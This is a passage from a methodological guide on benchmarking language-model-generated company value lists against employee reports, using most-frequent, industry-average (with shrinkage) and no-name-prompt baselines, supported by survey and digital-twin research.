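| H/Advisors | 455 companies in 19 markets, 2022 | single words | innovation 33%, integrity 32%, sustainability 25%, respect 20%, responsibility 20% |
| Oxford University | 221 UK companies, 2022 | 42 values | collaboration, integrity, excellence, customer service, creativity (in order) |
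| Barter and colleagues | 102 Australian companies, 2023 | 37 values | collaboration, integrity, excellence, respect, creativity (in order) |

Integrity is near the top of every count, and most include some form of teamwork. The share for innovation varies most, from 80% of companies to 33% or less, and much of that gap probably comes from how the researchers grouped synonyms.

Guiso and colleagues began with the most common word, integrity, which almost 52% of the companies listed. They merged it with ethics, the word companies most often used alongside it. They repeated this for the 50 most common values, which left nine categories. The integrity category, which grew to include accountability, trust, honesty and fairness, rose to 70%. But innovation overtook it after being merged with creativity, excellence, improvement, passion, pride, leadership, growth, performance, efficiency and results.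 A company that listed "results" but never mentioned new ideas would therefore count as advertising innovation.

Narrower definitions give much lower figures. In Conlon's count, 37 of the 150 companies (25%) named innovation. In the MIT Sloan count, which has 62 distinct values, no more than a third of companies listed any value outside the top four. The word "innovation" and its variants appeared in 33% of the H/Advisors reports, but the broader category of creativity and innovation appeared in 50%. Grouping words into categories also moved integrity from second place to fourth in that survey.

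Splitting a value has the opposite effect. Conlon counted "respect for all" (58 companies) separately from "respect for employees" (45). A merged value would cover 58 to 103 companies, depending on how many named both, so respect might move from third place to a clear second.

There is no single correct way to group values, because companies define the same words differently. Viney, Park and Brooks studied how 47 large UK financial firms explained their values. Of the firms that named integrity, 27% defined it in terms of honesty, 23% openness and 14% customer service. Customer service also appeared in 21% of the definitions of collaboration. If the coders count these explanations as well as the headings, customer service will rank higher.

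The results also depend on which companies are sampled. In the H/Advisors survey, ethics and integrity was the top category in Brazil, Japan, the UK and the US, but relatively few companies in Germany, Switzerland, Austria and the Netherlands mentioned it. The companies that Dominick and colleagues studied had all applied to be ranked as good employers, and 82% of them named excellence. Industries differ as well, which is why there is a separate industry-average list. The British and Australian surveys used the same codebook and have the same top three in the same order. This suggests that a shared codebook removes some of the disagreement, though large British and Australian companies may also simply be alike.

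Rankings change from year to year, but a new top value can mean less than it seems to. H/Advisors reported that innovation had overtaken integrity since the previous year. The number of companies listing integrity stayed at 146, while the number listing innovation rose from 134 to 152. But 55 of the 455 companies in the sample had been replaced between the two surveys, which could easily account for a lead of six. Barter and colleagues reproduce the older order in a table that dates the survey to 2022, so it is safer to take figures from the original report. In Britain, the Oxford Character Project's *The UK Values Report* (2022) calls collaboration the new number one value, but the previous comparable survey was seven years old, and a different set of companies or coders might explain part of the change.

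An evaluator should recount the values in a sample of firms using the project's own vocabulary. Copying the published figure "innovation, 80%" into a test where innovation means only new ideas would put the wrong value at the top of the baseline. Published counts are still useful for checking the recount. For example, a recount of large American firms that left out integrity would probably contain a mistake.

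### How many matches five common values earn

The MIT Sloan figures show how well a generic list does on official value sets. Integrity is on 65% of companies' lists, so guessing it for every company earns an average of 0.65 matches per company. Collaboration adds 0.53, customer focus 0.48 and respect 0.35. The total for the four is

0.65 + 0.53 + 0.48 + 0.35 = 2.01 matches.

The averages can be added even if companies that name one value tend to name another. No other value appears on more than a third of the lists, so a fifth guess adds at most 0.33 matches. The top five therefore match between 2.01 and 2.34 values on a company's official list, on average.

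Five values drawn at random from the 62 would match an average of 0.56 values on a company's list of seven (7 × 5 / 62), because each value on the list has a 5 in 62 chance of being drawn. Choosing the five most common values instead multiplies that score by about four, without using any information about the company. A generated list of five that matches two of a company's official values would therefore easily beat random guessing, but it would do no better than giving every company the five most common values.

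The calculation assumes that the coding has no errors. It also includes the judged company in the count, which makes almost no difference with more than 500 companies. The random figure assumes that the 62 values are the whole vocabulary, but they are only the ones that at least 1% of companies named, so the true figure is slightly lower. An earlier article by the same research team gives 64 values, which would barely change the result. The figures are also averages, and the top five will match four or five values at some companies and none at others.

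The vocabulary affects the result more than any of this. Dominick and colleagues sorted everything into 24 broad values, and the average company had 9.6 of them. Their top five match 3.79 values per company, but five random values would already match 2.0. With the nine categories of Guiso and colleagues, the average company covers only four, and the five most common match about 3.3. Even a perfect list could add at most about 0.7 matches, so a test with such broad categories could hardly detect a good generated list.

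Barter and colleagues found that 88% of the Australian companies listed at least one of the five most popular values, and 80% listed at least one of the top three. One match is enough for a company to count, so these figures do not show how many of these values the average company lists. Their discussion at one point describes the 80% as companies that share all three values, which does not follow from the counts.

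All of these numbers measure how well common values match companies' official values. They do not predict how well the same values would match employee reports, which are only weakly related to official values.

### Counting what employees report elsewhere

For the employee-side version, the evaluator replaces company statements with reports from employees of other organisations. Ideally, these employees answer the same question, in the same format, as employees of the organisation under evaluation. The evaluator lists each organisation's top values and counts how many lists include each value. Counting by organisation gives an employer with 5,000 respondents the same weight as one with 50. An evaluator who has already surveyed several organisations to see how much they differ can reuse those answers.

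The data in Dominick and colleagues' study allow a rough trial. For each of 62 companies, they obtained the five statements, out of 50 in a survey, that employees agreed with most. Only 25 statements ever made a company's top five. The most common were about new employees feeling welcome (53 companies), pride in telling others where one works (48), contributing to the community (38), excellent service to customers (30) and honest, ethical management (20). A list of these five would match companies' top-five statements 189 times in total, an average of 3.05 per company. The next most common statements each made the top five at 17 companies, so leaving out any one company would not change the list.

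One fixed list gets about three of the five right at an average company, while five statements drawn at random from the 25 would get one. The survey statements are not quite values, and companies with a long record of good employee ratings may be more alike than most. But a generated list's advantage over the fixed list would be roughly zero here even if it got three of the five right, which would look impressive.

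For ordinary workplaces, *Fit for one or fit for all?* (Lowman, Harms and Wood, 2024) gives average ratings for all 54 items of the Organizational Culture Profile, the set of phrases that employees can sort into piles. The ratings come from *Exploring the Relative Importance of Normative and Distinctive Organizational Preferences* (Wood, Lowman and colleagues, 2019), in which 723 participants across four samples described both their actual organisation and their ideal one. On the actual scale, 0 is highly uncharacteristic, 100 is highly characteristic and 50 is neither. The average actual rating of each value across organisations forms a normative profile.

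| Rank by actual rating | Item | Actual | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | being results oriented | 76.5 | 80.5 |
| 2 | an emphasis on quality | 74.9 | 89.6 |
| 3 | having high expectations for performance | 74.4 | 80.8 |
| 4 | working in collaboration with others | 74.2 | 81.2 |
| 5 | having a good reputation | 74.0 | 89.1 |
| 6 | being careful | 73.8 | 72.1 |
| 7 | respect for the individual's rights | 73.4 | 87.7 |
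| 8 | paying attention to detail | 73.2 | 84.5 |
| 32 | fairness | 62.9 | 88.6 |
| 40 | being innovative | 59.2 | 84.0 |

The baseline should use the actual ratings, which can differ a lot from the ideal ones. Fairness ranks third among the values people want and 32nd among those they report. The actual ratings differ just as much from companies' official lists. Innovation leads two of the company counts, but "being innovative" ranks 40th out of 54 in the actual ratings. Carefulness ranks sixth, though it isn't among the leading values in any of the company counts.

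The top five values in the table are results, quality, high expectations, collaboration and reputation. If the evaluator's vocabulary has a single entry for performance, results and high expectations become one value and carefulness joins the list. The order is also uncertain, because the items from second to eighth place are only 1.7 points apart and each average has a standard error of about one point, given 723 participants and the spread of their answers. The evaluator could treat reputation and carefulness as tied for the last place on the list and average the scores of the two possible lists.

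Integrity and customer focus, which many generated lists will include, have no card in the profile. A free-form list that contains them would lose points only because employees had no chance to choose them. The fair comparison is to have the model rank the same 54 items. According to the Culverhouse College of Business' *Best Practices, Not Individual Preferences, Bring Job Satisfaction*, the participants' occupations ranged from customer service to accounting, information technology and administration, so the profile may suit a mine or a hospital less well. The profile also averages over people, which gives more weight to any employer that supplied several participants.

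### Why the employee-side list is usually fairer and harder to beat

A baseline made from official statements can lose to a generated list because of the survey's subject matter rather than anything about the organisation. Dominick and colleagues used a survey mostly about how people are treated at work. When three raters matched its 25 recurring statements to the 24 official values, "people first" fitted ten of them. "Client-driven", the second most common official value, fitted none, because even the statement about customer service did not get all three raters' votes. Any generated list that emphasised the treatment of staff would beat the official baseline on this survey, whichever company it was supposed to describe. A baseline made from the same survey at other companies shares that emphasis, so the emphasis gives the generated list no advantage.

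General satisfaction is less of a worry, because if a satisfied workforce raises all its ratings by the same amount, the order of the values in the baseline stays the same. Happy employees do tend to give their employer high marks for everything. In the employee data of Guiso and colleagues, the scores for nine values each correlated between 0.83 and 0.96 with the overall opinion of the company as a place to work.

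The employee-side list is harder to beat because it contains the values that employees report at the largest shares of organisations. A fixed list's average number of matches is the sum of the shares for its values, the same addition that gave 2.01. No other fixed list of the same length, whether it comes from official statements, a consultant or a language model, can therefore match more employee-reported values on average across the organisations in the pool. To beat it consistently, a generated list has to change from one organisation to another, and the changes have to add more matches than they remove.

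This guarantee applies to the average organisation in the pool, when scores count matches. The official list may still do better at a particular firm, or when the only available employee reports come from another country, an older survey or a differently worded question. Computing both lists takes little work once the coding is done. If the official list is harder to beat, the evaluator should check whether the employees in the pool are a poor comparison for this organisation.

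## Building the industry-average list

A language model told only that a firm builds bridges can guess that the firm values safety, and it will probably be right. Safety is not among the values that companies in general name most often, so the generated list gains a match that the most-frequent list misses. An evaluator with no other baseline might conclude that the model had captured something about this particular firm. The industry-average list prevents that mistake because it contains the most common values at other organisations in the same industry, which probably include safety.

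### How official values differ by industry

Gordon (1991) argued that certain cultural characteristics are widespread within an industry and probably quite different from those in other industries. On this account, a company can change its culture only in ways that suit the industry's demands or have no bearing on them. Bridge builders can't neglect safety for long, but they can be formal or informal. If Gordon is right, the values particular to one firm mostly concern matters unaffected by its industry's demands.

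Official value statements differ by industry. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that every company in construction and engineering, and every one in health care services, named integrity, compared with less than 20% of internet companies. The internet figure is much stronger evidence than the construction figure, because the Culture 500 includes only nine construction and engineering companies. If each had the same 65% chance of naming integrity as companies in general, all nine would do so about 2% of the time, which is not negligible across 33 industries. The internet group has 28 companies, and chance would almost never produce a share below 20% in a group that size.

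Other values also vary by industry. In 122 codes of conduct from Fortune Global 500 firms, banks and oil companies emphasised courage, while retailers and pharmaceutical firms emphasised empathy.

An industry's list can be very similar to the list for all industries combined. H/Advisors published the five most common values in each industry for two consecutive years. In one year, the energy and utilities list was innovation, integrity, safety, sustainability and respect, which differs from the survey's overall top five only in having safety instead of responsibility. In the other year, the industry's list had the same five values as the overall one.

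### Whether employees report the same differences

The generated list has to match employee reports, so the industry average helps only if those reports also differ by industry. Some evidence suggests they do. When Sull and colleagues ranked industries by how favourably employees' reviews discussed innovation, semiconductor companies came first, at 2.5 standard deviations above the average industry, and regional banks came last, at 2.7 below. The raw differences may still be small.

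A study by Chaudhry, Yuan, Hu and Cooke found that cultural norms varied significantly between organisations but not between industries. The researchers analysed answers from 3,245 people at 424 organisations in 12 industries. An industry's growth rate and research spending explained 1% to 2% of the variation in norms, while leadership and personnel practices explained 12% to 15%. Human Synergistics, which owns the questionnaires the researchers used, summarises the study in *Does Industry Affect Organizational Culture?* (2020).

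Part of that contrast may come from the method. The same employees described both the leadership and the culture, so a disgruntled respondent could rate both poorly and make the link look stronger. Twelve industries are also a small sample for detecting differences between industries. More importantly, the survey measured three broad styles of behaviour: constructive, passive/defensive and aggressive/defensive. A hospital and a software company could be equally constructive but differ greatly in how much they emphasise safety. The study therefore gives good reason to expect little from an industry average when the employee survey covers general working climate, but weaker reason when the survey covers specific values.

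Human Synergistics advises organisations to compare themselves with organisations in general, not only with their own industry. An evaluator can build both an industry baseline and a general one from the same data.

*Set in Stone*, a much larger study by Li, Liu and colleagues, scored corporate culture from earnings calls, using a sample of 6,917 companies between 2002 and 2021. It attributed 86% of the variation in culture to stable differences between firms, 13% to chief executives and 1% to the year. But a company that stays in one industry has that industry's influence included in its own stable difference, so the 86% combines firm and industry effects and cannot settle the question. Still, if culture changes as slowly as the finding suggests, an evaluator who has too few recent employee reports from an industry can add some from earlier years.

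Where possible, the industry-average list should come from employee reports, like the most-frequent list. MIT Sloan's researchers compared companies' official values with employee reviews, ranking each company within its industry, and found no correlation. A company that emphasised collaboration more than its competitors did not receive more favourable comments about it. Because the rankings were within industries, the result does not show whether official values can predict differences between industries.

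### Choosing the industry and its members

A narrow industry category gives a more relevant average, but from fewer firms. Sull and colleagues mostly followed the Global Industry Classification Standard, which sorts companies into nested categories, and they varied the level to get enough companies. Sixteen of their 33 industries correspond to its narrowest level, 12 to the next and five to a broader one. They aimed for at least ten competitors in each industry and averaged 18, although airlines had only six. They preferred this standard because it predicts financial outcomes better than the alternatives, but that doesn't show it is the best at grouping companies with similar values.

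Broad categories can omit a value that the baseline should include. H/Advisors groups engineering, construction and real estate together, and neither of its two lists for that group includes safety. A list generated for a bridge builder could beat this baseline just by including safety, which the group's other members, such as property companies, have less reason to emphasise.

A sensible default is the narrowest category that contains at least ten organisations besides the one under evaluation. If the pool is large enough, the evaluator can also test which classification works best. For each of the other organisations, the evaluator builds a list from its peers under each classification and counts how many of that organisation's employee-reported values the list matches. The classification with the most matches gives the strongest baseline. The test has to exclude employee reports from the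 organisation under evaluation.

Some companies belong to several industries. Johnson & Johnson makes medical devices, drugs and consumer goods, and Sull and colleagues included it in more than one group. For such a company, the evaluator can average the industries' figures, weighted by the number of employees in each business. Leaving the company out then means removing it from each of those industries and from the overall average.

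It may be tempting to ask a language model what an industry values instead of counting, but models can be much better at describing what is typical than at describing how groups differ. The evidence for this comes from research on societies, not industries. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared models' estimates of social norms with people's ratings. Within a society, GPT-5's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.86 on average across 150 scenarios. When the comparison was between societies' ratings of the same scenario, the average correlation was only 0.27. All four models tested also placed societies too close together on most scenarios. If they do the same with industries, a model's list for construction will be too similar to its list for companies in general. (A prompt that names only the industry is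 still useful as a separate baseline.)

### Pulling small industries towards the overall average

With only five firms, one firm's unusual value can put a word on the industry list. Shrinkage reduces this problem by combining the industry's share with the overall share:

shrunk share = (n × industry share + k × overall share) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of firms in the industry, excluding the one under evaluation, and k sets how much weight the overall share gets. The effect is the same as adding k average firms to the industry. When n is much larger than k, the result depends mostly on the industry's own figure.

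The example below uses five invented bridge builders and sets k to 5, which gives the two shares equal weight. The overall shares for integrity, collaboration, customer focus and respect are the MIT Sloan figures, and the rest are invented.

| Value | Bridge builders naming it | Industry share | Overall share | Shrunk share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| integrity | 3 of 5 | 60% | 65% | 62.5% |
| collaboration | 2 of 5 | 40% | 53% | 46.5% |
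| safety | 4 of 5 | 80% | 10% | 45% |
| respect | 2 of 5 | 40% | 35% | 37.5% |
| customer focus | 1 of 5 | 20% | 48% | 34% |
| frugality | 2 of 5 | 40% | 2% | 21% |

Shrinkage replaces frugality with customer focus in the top five. Without it, frugality would make the list because two of the five firms happen to name it, while only one names customer focus. Safety stays on the list despite its low overall share because four of the five firms name it, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

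The value of k should depend on how much industries really differ. Suppose that the overall share for integrity is 65%, and that the shares in industries of about ten firms have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Some of that spread is sampling noise. The variance of the observed shares is 0.25², or 0.0625, and noise contributes roughly 0.65 × 0.35 / 10, or 0.023. Subtracting leaves about 0.040, which corresponds to real differences with a standard deviation of 20 points. If the true shares follow a beta distribution, a common model for proportions, then

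k = p(1 − p) / τ² − 1

where p is the overall share and τ² is the variance of the real differences. This gives 0.2275 / 0.040 − 1, or about 5. If the real differences had a standard deviation of only 10 points, k would be about 22, and five firms would supply just 19% of the shrunk share. If nothing remained after subtracting the noise, the evaluator would have no evidence that industries differ on that value and should use the overall share.

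A separate k for each value is more accurate in principle. For the value "safety", which has an overall share of 10%, real differences of 20 points would give a k of 1.25, and the five bridge builders would supply 80% of the result. But estimates of k for dozens of rare values are unreliable, so using a single k and checking whether other reasonable settings change the list is simpler.

The same formula works for employees' average ratings, where k is the variance between organisations in the same industry divided by the variance between industries. If ratings scarcely differ between industries, as Chaudhry and colleagues' results suggest for broad cultural norms, k is very large and the industry average is almost the same as the overall average.

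### Country, size and ownership

A generated list can also gain matches from facts such as the country where a firm operates. In the H/Advisors survey, companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK ranked employees and partners among their top priorities, while those in China, Hong Kong, Japan, Singapore and Indonesia seldom mentioned them. Country is therefore usually the first detail to add after industry. Using peers from the same country also avoids some differences in language and how people use rating scales.

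The case for matching on size or ownership is less certain. Charities and companies plausibly report different values, and an evaluator can collect statements from both. Bourne, Jenkins and Parry (2017), in *Mapping Espoused Organizational Values*, built an inventory from 3,112 value items at 554 British and American organisations, including non-profits. A stock market listing may matter less. Li and colleagues measured culture from employee reviews and found little change around the time firms went public. Listed and private firms could still differ for other reasons, such as age.

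The peer group gets small quickly as characteristics are added. A pool of 500 firms spread over 33 industries has about 15 per industry, and dividing these by three sizes and two types of ownership leaves two or three firms in each group. Instead of relying on such small groups, the evaluator can apply shrinkage in steps, pulling the average for Swiss insurers towards the average for all insurers, and that towards the average for all firms. The evaluator can also estimate the effect of size across the whole pool. If large firms name diversity ten percentage points more often than small ones in most industries, the evaluator can adjust the industry's share by that amount without a separate group of large insurers.

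Shrinkage helps with small numbers, but a peer group can also become so narrow that it describes the firm itself. Many countries have only one national postal operator, so "national postal operator in this country" identifies the organisation without naming it. Firms in a group may also share a history. Li and colleagues found that a firm's culture when it went public strongly predicted its later culture, so two firms that were once a single company might resemble each other for years. A baseline built from one would therefore contain information about the other. A generated list that only tied with that baseline might still be specific to the organisation, and the evaluator would wrongly dismiss it as generic.

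An evaluator can check whether a peer group is too narrow by giving its description to someone who knows the industry and asking which organisation it brings to mind. If the person can name the firm, the description is too narrow. This check is useful because no particular number of firms marks the threshold. The evaluator should also choose peers by characteristics such as industry and country, never by their values. Selecting "construction firms known for frugality" as peers for a frugal construction firm would put frugality into the baseline.

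### When a list fits the industry but not the firm

Suppose employees at one bridge builder report safety, collaboration, careful work, loyalty and thrift. The most-frequent list matches only collaboration. The industry-average list matches safety, collaboration and careful work, and so does the generated list. The generated list therefore has a margin of two over the most-frequent list and zero over the industry average. It is specific to bridge builders, but there is no evidence that it is specific to this one. Matching loyalty or thrift could have provided that evidence, but the generated list includes neither.

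Adding detail to a value may only make it more specific to the industry, not to the organisation. Alaska Airlines and the consultancy McKinsey both emphasise customer service, and MIT Sloan Management Review praises them for turning that value into concrete behaviour. Alaska's guidelines include "engage with kindness" and "offer assistance", which would be odd advice for a consultancy but suit almost any airline. McKinsey's "obligation to dissent" is a better candidate for an organisation-specific value, since the phrase has had a well-defined meaning within the firm for decades.

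A tie with the industry average doesn't prove that the generated list reflects only the industry. If the bridge builder's employees had reported exactly the values on the industry list, even a perfect generated list could only have tied. Nor is a generated list shown to be specific to the organisation if it beats the industry average but not the most-frequent list. That result usually means that the firm is unusual for its industry or that the industry average comes from too few firms.

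An industry-specific list is good enough for some purposes. A trade association could use one to draft a shared code of conduct, and a software supplier could use one as the default for a chatbot it sells to many construction firms. A start-up with no employees to survey might also reasonably begin with one. But it would be little help to a job applicant choosing between two bridge builders, or to managers planning to merge them, because both firms would get much the same list.

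## Asking the model without naming the organisation

Counting the values that other organisations list shows which values are common, but not which ones a particular language model writes by default. To find those defaults, the evaluator gives the same model a no-name prompt, which is the original prompt with the organisation's name and particulars removed. Because the model and the request stay the same, any difference between the two lists comes from the removed details or from random variation between runs.

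Comparing the generated list with the no-name list is useful even before employees have answered any questions. If each list has ten values and they share eight, those eight produce the same matches on both, so the generated list can have at most two more matches than the no-name list. If they share all ten, the organisation's details can only have affected the order.

The no-name list can be a weak baseline. Like any fixed list, it can't do better on average than the most-frequent list built from employee reports. A generated list may therefore beat the no-name list but lose to the most-frequent list. In that case, the organisation's details improved the model's answer, but not enough to beat a list made without a model.

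### What has to stay the same

The evaluator should use the same model version, wording, list length and settings whether or not the prompt names the organisation. The settings include temperature (which controls how random the output is), the amount of reasoning, and access to web search. If one prompt asks for ten ranked values and the other for "some company values", the difference in requests may be the only reason the scores differ.

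For an invented firm, the original prompt might be "List the ten values that Acme Bridges puts first in practice, most important first". The no-name version replaces "Acme Bridges" with "an organisation". Writing "a typical organisation" would change the request to one for an average. The model may ask which organisation the user means. An instruction to answer without asking questions solves this, but it has to go into both prompts.

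Details about the organisation can reach the model even if the evaluator's prompt leaves them out. A company's chatbot may have a system prompt that names the company, and an assistant with memory may have stored the user's employer from an earlier conversation. The evaluator should start a new conversation each time, from an account with no connection to the organisation. GPT-4's run without base values for PROTECT resembled a no-name prompt, but Mittal and colleagues pooled its output with the other values instead of using it as a baseline.

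Language models seem to have similar default ideas about work. Fu and Shi (2025), in *You Are Rejected!*, gave 12 models a personality questionnaire that companies use when hiring software engineers. The models' answers mostly correlated above 0.7 with one another, but mostly between 0.3 and 0.5 with the company's reference answers. For example, the company's reference answer to "I long for success" was 3 on a scale from 1 to 9, where 5 is neutral and lower numbers mean disagreement. Fu and Shi conclude that the models tend to describe an ideal worker in general and neglect what the company needs. The evidence is thin because each model answered only one questionnaire, once, and one model's answers correlated at 0.78 with the reference answers. But if models have a similar default idea of a good employer, their lists for different firms will have many values in common.

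### A ladder of prompts

The prompt used to generate a list usually contains several kinds of information. The evaluator can add them one at a time to find out which kind helped. The invented scores below show the average number of matches with the ten values employees reported most often.

| Prompt | How it describes the organisation | Matches | What a gain means |
|---|---|---|---|
| No particulars | "an organisation" | 4.2 | starting point |
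| Invented name | a made-up name | 4.2 | over no particulars: any name changes the list |
| Industry and size | "a bridge builder with 400 employees" | 5.1 | over no particulars: facts shared with similar firms help |
| Name only | the real name | 5.2 | over industry and size: the model has learned something about this firm |
| Name plus documents | the real name and internal documents | 6.3 | over name only: the documents add information |

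The full prompt produces 2.1 more matches than the no-name prompt. The industry and size account for 0.9 of these, the name for 0.1 and the documents for 1.1. Almost half of the gain therefore comes from details that any bridge builder of that size would share, but a consultant who showed the client only the first and last scores could give the impression that all of it was specific to the firm.

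The name-only prompt can score lower than the industry-and-size prompt if the firm is little known, because the model may not be able to infer what the firm does from its name. For such a firm, the evaluator should also try a prompt that gives the name, industry and size, so that the name is the only addition to the industry-and-size prompt. At the last step, the evaluator needs to check whether the documents include the firm's published values, because the model may copy them.

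The invented name controls for the effect of having any name in the prompt. A model might write a more distinctive list when given a name, even one it has never encountered. The invented name should not belong to a real firm or suggest an industry, which rules out "Northern Bridges". No study seems to have tested this control on value sets, but *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) describes a related method. The method swaps names between texts so that a model can't connect a text with events it learned about in training, though this distorts the meaning somewhat. An evaluator could similarly replace the real name in the bridge builder's documents with an invented one. If the score stays at 6.3, the documents are enough to produce it without the real name.

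Describing the organisation in the prompt can change a model's output a lot. In *A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility* (2025), models rated statements about ethics and social responsibility fairly uniformly when the prompt gave them no role, but their ratings differed widely once it assigned them a type of organisational culture. Only employee reports can show whether a list changed in this way is better.

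An experiment on firms' accounts illustrates why the name-only step is worth including. In *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?*, Efe, Sapra and Ahmed (2026) asked a language model whether a company would later have to correct its published accounts. They compared 109 investor calls that preceded such corrections with 218 calls by similar firms. The score was the share of comparisons in which the model gave the higher risk to the right firm, so 0.5 was chance. The model scored 0.665 with the full transcript and 0.651 with only the firm's name and the date. Someone who saw only the first figure might have credited the transcript with nearly all of the model's success. The transcript may still have added something, since it improved a combined prediction that already included the name-only score by 0.060, but the 95% interval ran from −0.01 to 0.13.

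Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, tested most of the steps in a ladder for individual people, giving models progressively more information about each person. The models used information collected earlier to predict answers that 500 members of a Dutch panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly, gave in 2023. Without any information about the person, GPT-5.4 predicted 47.8% of a person's answers exactly. With 34 background facts, such as age and household type, the figure rose to 50.7%. A written summary of the person's earlier answers raised it to 52.1%, and adding the earlier answers closest in meaning to the new questions raised it to 53.1%. The background facts therefore supplied more than half of the total gain of 5.3 percentage points.

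### What 500 answers add to a model of one person

The closest experiment to a no-name comparison also concerns individuals. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested "digital twins", which are language models prompted to answer questions as a particular real person would. Each twin's prompt contained the person's answers to over 500 questions about demographics, personality, cognitive abilities and economic preferences, roughly 128,000 characters in all. The researchers then invited the same people to 19 new studies, on topics from hiring algorithms to misinformation, and gave each twin the same questions as its human counterpart. Together, the studies had 164 outcomes and 1,784 different participants.

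They compared the full twins with three simpler alternatives. The first received only 14 demographic facts. The second, the "empty persona", received no information about the person, so it is equivalent to a no-name prompt. The third chose randomly from the answer scale, without a language model.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
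| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None (empty persona) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. Random answers score 0.629 because they are often fairly close, so an accuracy of 0.748 is only 0.119 higher than random answering.

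The full twins scored 0.748, a gain of 0.119 over random answers (0.629). The empty persona, which had no information about the person, scored 0.734, a gain of 0.105, or about 88% of the full twins' gain. Adding over 500 of the person's answers produced the remaining 12%, most of which was already available from demographics. The full twins' advantage over the empty persona was statistically significant, but their advantage over the demographic version was not (p = 0.37).

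The correlations are less discouraging. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues correlated people's answers with those of their twins, then averaged the correlations over the outcomes. On this measure, the empty persona achieved only about 40% of the full twins' gain over random answers, and the demographic version about 73%. The personal information therefore helped to tell people apart, although an average correlation of 0.197 is still weak.

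Accuracy barely reflects this because a prediction near the middle of everyone's answers is rarely far wrong. In the researchers' example, two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. The demographic version predicts 3 for both, so each prediction is off by one point. The full twins predict 3 and 5, which gives the same accuracy, but now the person with the higher rating has the higher prediction. Similarly, in the actual data for this outcome, the correlation rose from 0.105 with demographics to 0.555 with full information, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

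The empty persona's prompt contains nothing about the person, but it still reached a correlation of 0.080 because participants in some studies saw different versions of a question. If one version leads both people and the model to give higher answers, their answers will correlate even though the model can't distinguish one person from another. The same could happen in a test of organisations if some employees received a differently worded survey and the prompts matched the wording each employee saw.

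The number of matches between two value lists resembles accuracy, because a list of common values scores well at most organisations. To get the equivalent of the correlation, the evaluator has to compare one value at a time across several organisations. For frugality, the evaluator would check whether the model ranks it higher at the firms whose employees rank it higher. A list produced without the organisation's name ranks frugality the same everywhere, so it can't get any credit on this measure.

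Peng and colleagues also found that the full twins' answers were closer to the empty persona's (an average distance of 0.175 of the scale) than to those of the people they represented (0.252). The correlations were lower for outcomes where one answer was more socially desirable, which is a bad sign for lists of corporate values, since almost every entry sounds desirable. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than GPT-4.1, which reached a correlation of 0.232 at its best setting.

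### Later evidence from individuals

Personal information appeared more useful in *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026). Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 members of a German household panel and tested them on 183 held-back questions. The best correlation was 0.590, three times the 0.197 in the earlier experiment. Results improved with more information, though the last quarter added little. The held-back questions came from the same panel as the information, so they may have been easier to predict than the new studies that Peng and colleagues used. Kinzinger and Hartmann also found that models were more accurate when given people's original answers than when given a written summary of them, at least when the models had all the information. An evaluator who gives a model internal documents might therefore start with the originals.

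In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) examined how models use a description they are given. They built 14,000 synthetic respondents from real participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each prompt described one person using 31 attributes, including country, age, education and 21 personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions on topics such as trust, religion and immigration.

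The models' answers correlated at only 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the people described, but at 0.59 and 0.55 with the answer expected of someone with that profile. Real people's answers correlated with the expected answer at 0.44, so the models were closer to the typical answer for a profile than the people who had it. The attributes also influenced the models too much, producing between 2.4 and 3.2 times as much variance in their answers as in people's answers, where they accounted for 19% of the variance.

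If models treat organisations the same way, the industry-and-size prompt will produce a stereotype of a bridge builder, and the answers will vary less than real bridge builders do. The stereotype may also depend on the words in the prompt. On the question of personal responsibility for climate change, a person's concern for nature accounted for 62% of what Suchecki and Florès could predict in GPT-5-mini's answers, but 25% of what they could predict in people's answers, where the country mattered more. A model told that a firm is "family-owned" might similarly add loyalty to its list of values because the ideas are related, whether or not employees at family firms report more loyalty than others.

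Telling a model about a person sometimes doesn't measurably improve how well it predicts that person's answers. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, compared two models' answers with those of American participants in the World Values Survey. They asked the models 31 questions, each with and without a description of the person based on up to eight demographic attributes. Random guessing matched 27.3% of people's answers. Llama-2-13B matched 37.0% without the description and 36.6% with it, while Qwen3-4B matched 39.1% without and 39.8% with it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

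Taday Morocho and colleagues write in their abstract that such descriptions significantly reduce performance in many cases, but their overall results show no such loss, and the larger changes were concentrated in a few questions and small demographic groups. Both models were also small, and each answered only once per question and person. The paper still makes a sound recommendation, which is that researchers report a matched baseline (the same prompt without the description) alongside any results from synthetic respondents.

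### No direct test on organisations

The experiments on twins and synthetic respondents all concern individuals. The restatement experiment concerns firms, but it is about predicting accounting corrections. No published study appears to have compared value lists from prompts with and without an organisation's name against what its employees report. *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers* (2026) comes closer by simulating the moral views of 25 chief executives, from demographics in one version and from text in another. The correlations it reports for both versions are weak and not statistically significant, and a chief executive's morals are not the same as what employees say the organisation values.

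It is hard to predict whether a test on organisations would come out better or worse. A large company has a far longer public record than a private individual, so its name alone could give the model more information. Averages over hundreds of employees are also less noisy than one person's answer to one question, which makes a real gain easier to detect. But organisations may differ less in their values than people do in their attitudes, and most small firms have left little trace in a model's training data. The 88% from the twins experiment is therefore a reason to include a no-name prompt, but it doesn't show how well that prompt would score on organisations.

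### Clues that remain without the name

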